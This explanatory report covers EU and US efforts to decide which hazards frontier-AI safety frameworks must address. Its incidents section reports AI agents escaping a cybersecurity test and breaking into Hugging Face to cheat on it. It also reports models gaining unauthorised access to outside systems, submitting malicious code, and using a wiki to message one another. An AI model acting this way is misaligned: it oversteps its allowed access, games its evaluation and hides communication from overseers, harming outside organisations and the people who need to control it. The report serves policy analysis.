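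In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025), a legal scholar at Stockholm University, traces this problem to the Act itself. She argues that lawmakers used "systemic risk" to stand in for their uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do, and so left private companies to make key decisions about what the term covers. The Code's drafters had a reason for some of this freedom. They wrote in March that they wanted to avoid fixing "an inappropriately small set of systemic risks" while so much was uncertain. An open process can take in a new hazard faster than a legislature can, but it also makes it easy for a company to leave out a well-known hazard that it would rather not address.

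Lawmakers can still act directly on hazards that the Code leaves optional for developers to address. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, an amendment to the AI Act in July 2026 prohibited two of them: AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate content made without consent.

### Who signed

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code, according to a chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*. Mistral had recently joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the AI Act for two years, a request the Commission refused, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. A company could thus oppose the law's timing and still prefer the Code to devising its own way to comply.

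Meta refused to sign the Code. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, who said that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) adds that Meta had earlier complained that the Commission's work on general-purpose AI stifled innovation. In that statement, Kaplan named no hazard that Meta thought the Code should have left out. He may have been objecting to the copyright rules, the reporting duties or the safety chapter, so the refusal is little evidence of Meta's view of manipulation or discrimination.

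The lawmakers thought the Code's drafters had cut duties that the Act contained, while Kaplan and Meta thought they had added duties beyond it. By not signing, Meta avoided the Code's procedures, but it also cannot rely on the Code's list of hazards. It has to show in some other way that it has assessed its systemic risks, so the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) matters even more to Meta. Signatories could still be found in breach of the Act, because under the Code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

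Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, which committed it to addressing all four compulsory hazards and searching for others. It supported that chapter but called other requirements in the code harmful to innovation and said the copyright rules overreached. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

In a statement published with the European Commission's final text, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter tried again to settle the meaning of "specific". They said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed that threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, make it easier for providers to contest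 the presumption, or consider measures other than computing power.

They also asked for enforcement priorities that would describe the duties as "only applying to risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities". This request is about which risks a provider must assess, while the argument about hundreds of models is about how many providers the rules cover. The Commission could limit the rules to ten companies and still expect those ten to examine discrimination. If it also adopted the chairs' wording, a provider that judged mental health risks or hiring bias not "specific" to the frontier, and analysed them no further, would face little risk of action from the AI Office, whose enforcement powers began in August 2026.

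## How incidents, legislation and enforcement have decided disputes since 2025

In July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, agents running on two OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. The breach made it much harder to defend Hugging Face's March 2025 position that loss of control, as the Code's draft defined it, was closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

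Since 2025, incidents, new laws and regulators' demands have settled several disputes that argument had not resolved, but rarely by adding a hazard to a safety framework.

### AI agents that attacked real systems

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). According to Stan, the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

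Other developers had similar incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, using information it found online and credentials it guessed. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In a July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted.

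All three companies' frameworks already covered loss of control, and only Anthropic's voluntary policy left out cyberattacks. The incidents therefore gave developers almost nothing new to list, but they did change how much work went into hazards already there. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after the breach. In September it also announced an internal procedure for reporting misalignment faster, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes. (Misalignment here means models taking unexpected actions.)

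The incidents also exposed disagreement about what companies must report. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death and serious harm to health, property or the environment. It also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

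OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages that its agents had entered in May. Independent security researchers revealed that case. RubyGems had suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI maintains that its agents used the site for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

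An incident on a dormant German-language wiki is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months, using the site to pass messages to one another. The Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says the episode fits neither category cleanly. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the incident to the regulator. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not, whereas The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesman who said that it had, but would not say when.

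Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face breach but might not require one for future incidents. California's SB 53 requires less. Developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face breach injured nobody. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena conclude from the case that the United States needs better rules on sharing information about such incidents.

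Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replies that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. According to Constantin, other lawyers think the Act's research exemption includes testing. If they are right, a company could list loss of control as a hazard, test for it as the Code requires, and face no penalty under the Act if the test harms an outsider.

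### Sexual images made with Grok

The Commission first responded to the images made with Grok under the Digital Services Act, opening a formal investigation into X in January 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material had appeared on the platform. The Digital Services Act regulates platforms, so the investigation concerned what X had done about the risks of offering Grok to its users.

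Lawmakers then banned the systems themselves through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that added a ninth prohibited practice to the AI Act. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate intimate content without consent or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's summary of the law, *AI Act*, gives "nudification" apps as an example. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office enforces the ban where one company provides both the system and the underlying model, or where the system is part of a very large platform. Grok on X appears to meet both conditions. National authorities handle most other systems.

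None of this put the hazard into a safety framework. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still have no threshold for it, and the Code still lets each provider decide whether it is a systemic risk. A ban has one big advantage over an entry in a framework, which is that an official enforcing it does not have to show that mass humiliation counts as "severe", or that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, because lawmakers have already made that decision. But the ban applies to AI systems, so a company that supplies only the underlying model may feel little pressure from it to check its training data or test the model before release.

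In the US, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, whichever model produced them, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

### Companion chatbots

Families sued over alleged harms from companion chatbots before most regulators addressed them. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and the start-up Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of Character.AI's chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Both families argued that the product had contributed to the death, which the companies disputed.

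In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case proceed. She treated the app as a product for some claims and declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The ruling mattered to the whole industry because companies that can be sued over product defects have a financial reason to look for them, but it did not require any company to address emotional dependence in a safety framework.

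In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The agency used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It could still obtain evidence that outsiders lack, since companies hold the records of long conversations.

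A month later, California enacted Senate Bill 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. People injured by an operator's violation of the law can sue. The duties fall on the company that offers the chatbot to the public, even if another company built the model. The law settled an argument about which company is responsible, but did not decide whether the hazard belongs in a framework for frontier models.

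OpenAI's response shows that a company can address a hazard without including it in its safety framework. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. The governance framework it published the following May did not list either as a hazard. OpenAI may test thoroughly for emotional reliance, but it has not said publicly what result would make it restrict or delay a model.

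### From SB 1047 to SB 53

By then, California's governor had vetoed one bill on catastrophic risks and the state had later passed another. The table compares the hazards in those two bills with those in the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The last column includes only the risks for which the government could block a model.

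| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Anthropic's draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Weapons | CBRN | CBRN | Biological |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | By a model without meaningful human oversight | Included |
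| Other serious crimes by a model acting largely alone | Included | Murder, assault, extortion and theft | Not named |
| Evading human control | Not named | Included | Included |
| Other harms of similar gravity | Included | Absent | Not named |
| Manipulation, discrimination, mental health, sexual images | Not named | Absent | Not named |

The two California bills list fairly similar hazards. SB 53 raised the damage threshold, dropped the open-ended category and added evasion of control. It also covers cyberattacks on targets other than critical infrastructure, but it doesn't name cases where a model gives a human hacker precise instructions.

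The duties attached to the lists changed much more. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required yearly independent audits and the ability to shut a model down. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework, follow it and report certain incidents. Opponents of SB 1047 objected mostly to its duties. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and several members of Congress asked Governor Newsom to veto it.

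In July 2024, Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047, chiefly to stop the state from enforcing the rules before any harm had happened and to remove a planned state agency. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted many of them, and Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it anyway. In his veto message, he objected to the bill's choice of models, saying it singled out the largest and most expensive ones regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He did not propose a different list of catastrophes.

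Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed the advice of experts Newsom had convened and relied mainly on transparency. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked the governor to let companies satisfy California's requirements by following the EU's Code or an agreement with the federal government. The legislature also dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030. Pressure from companies helps explain why SB 53 is much less strict than SB 1047. It explains less about which hazards the bill covers, because neither bill covered discrimination or manipulation and companies had no need to lobby for their removal.

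The first prominent accusation under SB 53 also did not concern which hazards a framework must cover. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The law holds a company to what it wrote in its framework, so the dispute was about the meaning of one sentence that OpenAI had drafted.

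### The fight over federal law

A federal law that overrode state AI laws would let Congress decide which hazards a safety framework must address, even in California. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The order also told the advisers not to propose overriding state child-safety laws, which would leave most chatbot laws that protect children in place.

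Anthropic's draft combined an override with a blocking power that would cover only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's controls. It would be narrower than SB 53 on weapons, and the risk would also have to be foreseeable and imminent. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny. AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

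Safety advocates attacked the draft within days. Hashim called it much weaker than Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic said it would rewrite the passage on state laws, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see its proposals written as a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz).

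The criticism was about the government's powers, the evaluators and the override. Hardly anyone in this dispute wanted discrimination or mental health added to the list of hazards. Most critics were worried about catastrophic risks, and they broadly agreed with Anthropic on which hazards to cover but wanted stronger rules about them.

### What the AI Office can do

The EU, unlike the US Congress, already has a law and an office to enforce it. The AI Office prefers to start with conversation. European Commission guidance calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and a provider discuss how to improve its risk assessments, the Office's "first tool of choice". If these are not enough, the Office can do the following:

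- demand documents and information (Article 91)
- evaluate a model and obtain access to it for that purpose (Article 92)
- require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93)
- impose a fine (Article 101)

A fine can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. A separate regulation, in force since 10 August, governs how the Commission obtains access to models, appoints independent experts and hears a provider's defence before imposing a fine, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

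The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request will get a second one, and can be fined if it still does not answer.

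By October the Office had turned to the incidents and had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after judging the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), whose findings Constantin relays. Virkkunen said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In September a Commission spokesman had warned that the EU could recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

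The Office has few people for this work. In June 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). If the unit supervised only the 5 to 15 companies that the Code's drafters had in mind, it would have about three to eight people for each. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

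### Has the Office questioned anyone's choice of hazards?

No published account describes the AI Office asking a provider why it left out a hazard. The known questions concern security, outside evaluation, monitoring and copyright. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and reduce such risks. Those questions could concern the selection of hazards, but they could equally concern cybersecurity or incident reports, which the same article covers.

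Officials may also have raised a missing hazard privately in a compliance dialogue. Providers must document how they selected their risks, so the Office has the material it would need to do so. In its announcement of 3 August, the European Commission named the Code's four compulsory hazards and added "threats to fundamental rights" to the examples of large-scale harm that providers must address. This addition has no legal force, but a provider that had dismissed discrimination without much thought would be unwise to ignore it.

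The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office, could bring a neglected hazard to the Commission's attention. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a systemic risk, which allows the Commission to request information, evaluate models and demand measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

So far the panel's attention has also followed the incidents. It held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists cyber offence, misuse and "emergent systemic risks" among the panel's areas of expertise, but does not name discrimination or mental health. Two of the panel's members, Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, helped write the Code's safety chapter.

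The Office has good reason to begin with hazards that every provider accepts. It has a small staff and new powers, and a provider that objected to a question about containment would look reckless. Demanding tests for hiring bias would first lead to an argument over the meaning of "specific", which the Office might lose in court.

### Changing the Code or going to court

The AI Office could avoid some of that argument by revising the Code. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, it must encourage and facilitate reviews of such codes, particularly as technical standards emerge. A revision could move a hazard from the optional list to the compulsory one, or the reverse. The new version would bind only the signatories that accepted it, so the drafters would again have to consider which companies might leave.

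Campaigners and companies will probably want different revisions. Martino Lena wants the next version to leave judgements to providers but require them to disclose those judgements in a form that the Office can compare across companies. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* asks for flexible rules and a "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based approach", which companies could cite against any new compulsory hazard.

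The Commission's stronger option is to approve a code under Article 56 and give it general validity across the EU. It could also publish guidelines on what counts as a systemic risk, as the AI Office suggested during the drafting. Neither step would let it go beyond Article 3(65), whose meaning only the EU's courts can settle.

Such a case would probably begin with a fine. If the AI Office fined a provider for never assessing discrimination, the provider could challenge the decision before the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine under Article 101. The judges might then have to decide what "specific to the high-impact capabilities" means.

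If the court chose the lawmakers' reading, every provider of a covered model would have to assess discrimination. A signatory could not rely on the Code's optional list, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The drafters' narrow reading might also create a problem for the Code, because a company that had not signed it, such as Meta, could cite the persuasion experiments to argue that manipulation fails the same test. The court could also annul the fine over a procedural mistake and leave the definition as unclear as before.

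A campaign group would find it harder to bring the question to court. Anyone can use the AI Office's complaint tool to report providers of AI systems that the Office supervises, and companies that build on a model can report its developer through their own channel. The Office decides what to do about both kinds of report.

### How often each route appears

The table counts the cases described here and in the history of the Code. The numbers are small, and some cases could fit under more than one heading.

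| Route | Cases | Effect on the lists of hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated minimum list | 2: the EU's Code and SB 53 | Both require weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control; the Code adds manipulation |
| Separate law | 3 hazards: sexual images, companion chatbots, discrimination | All three stayed off the compulsory lists |
| Revision after an incident | 1: OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach | More work on existing hazards; no new one known |
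| Regulatory pressure | 2: the AI Office's requests and the FTC's chatbot inquiry | None known |
| Refusal to sign | 1: Meta | Meta has to justify its own list |
| Litigation | 2: the Garcia and Raine lawsuits | No ruling on any framework's list |

Negotiated lists seem to be the only route by which a new hazard has entered a company's documents. That hazard is manipulation, which OpenAI and Anthropic include in their compliance frameworks. Meta is the only large developer known to have refused the four hazards as a package, so refusal is rarer than the public arguments about the Code might suggest.

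Legislators have mostly used separate laws for hazards whose victims can already be identified. This was quick for sexual images, with less than a year between the investigation of X and the start of the ban. It has been much slower for discrimination, where the Code's drafters were relying partly on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools. Help Net Security reports that the AI Omnibus has postponed those rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
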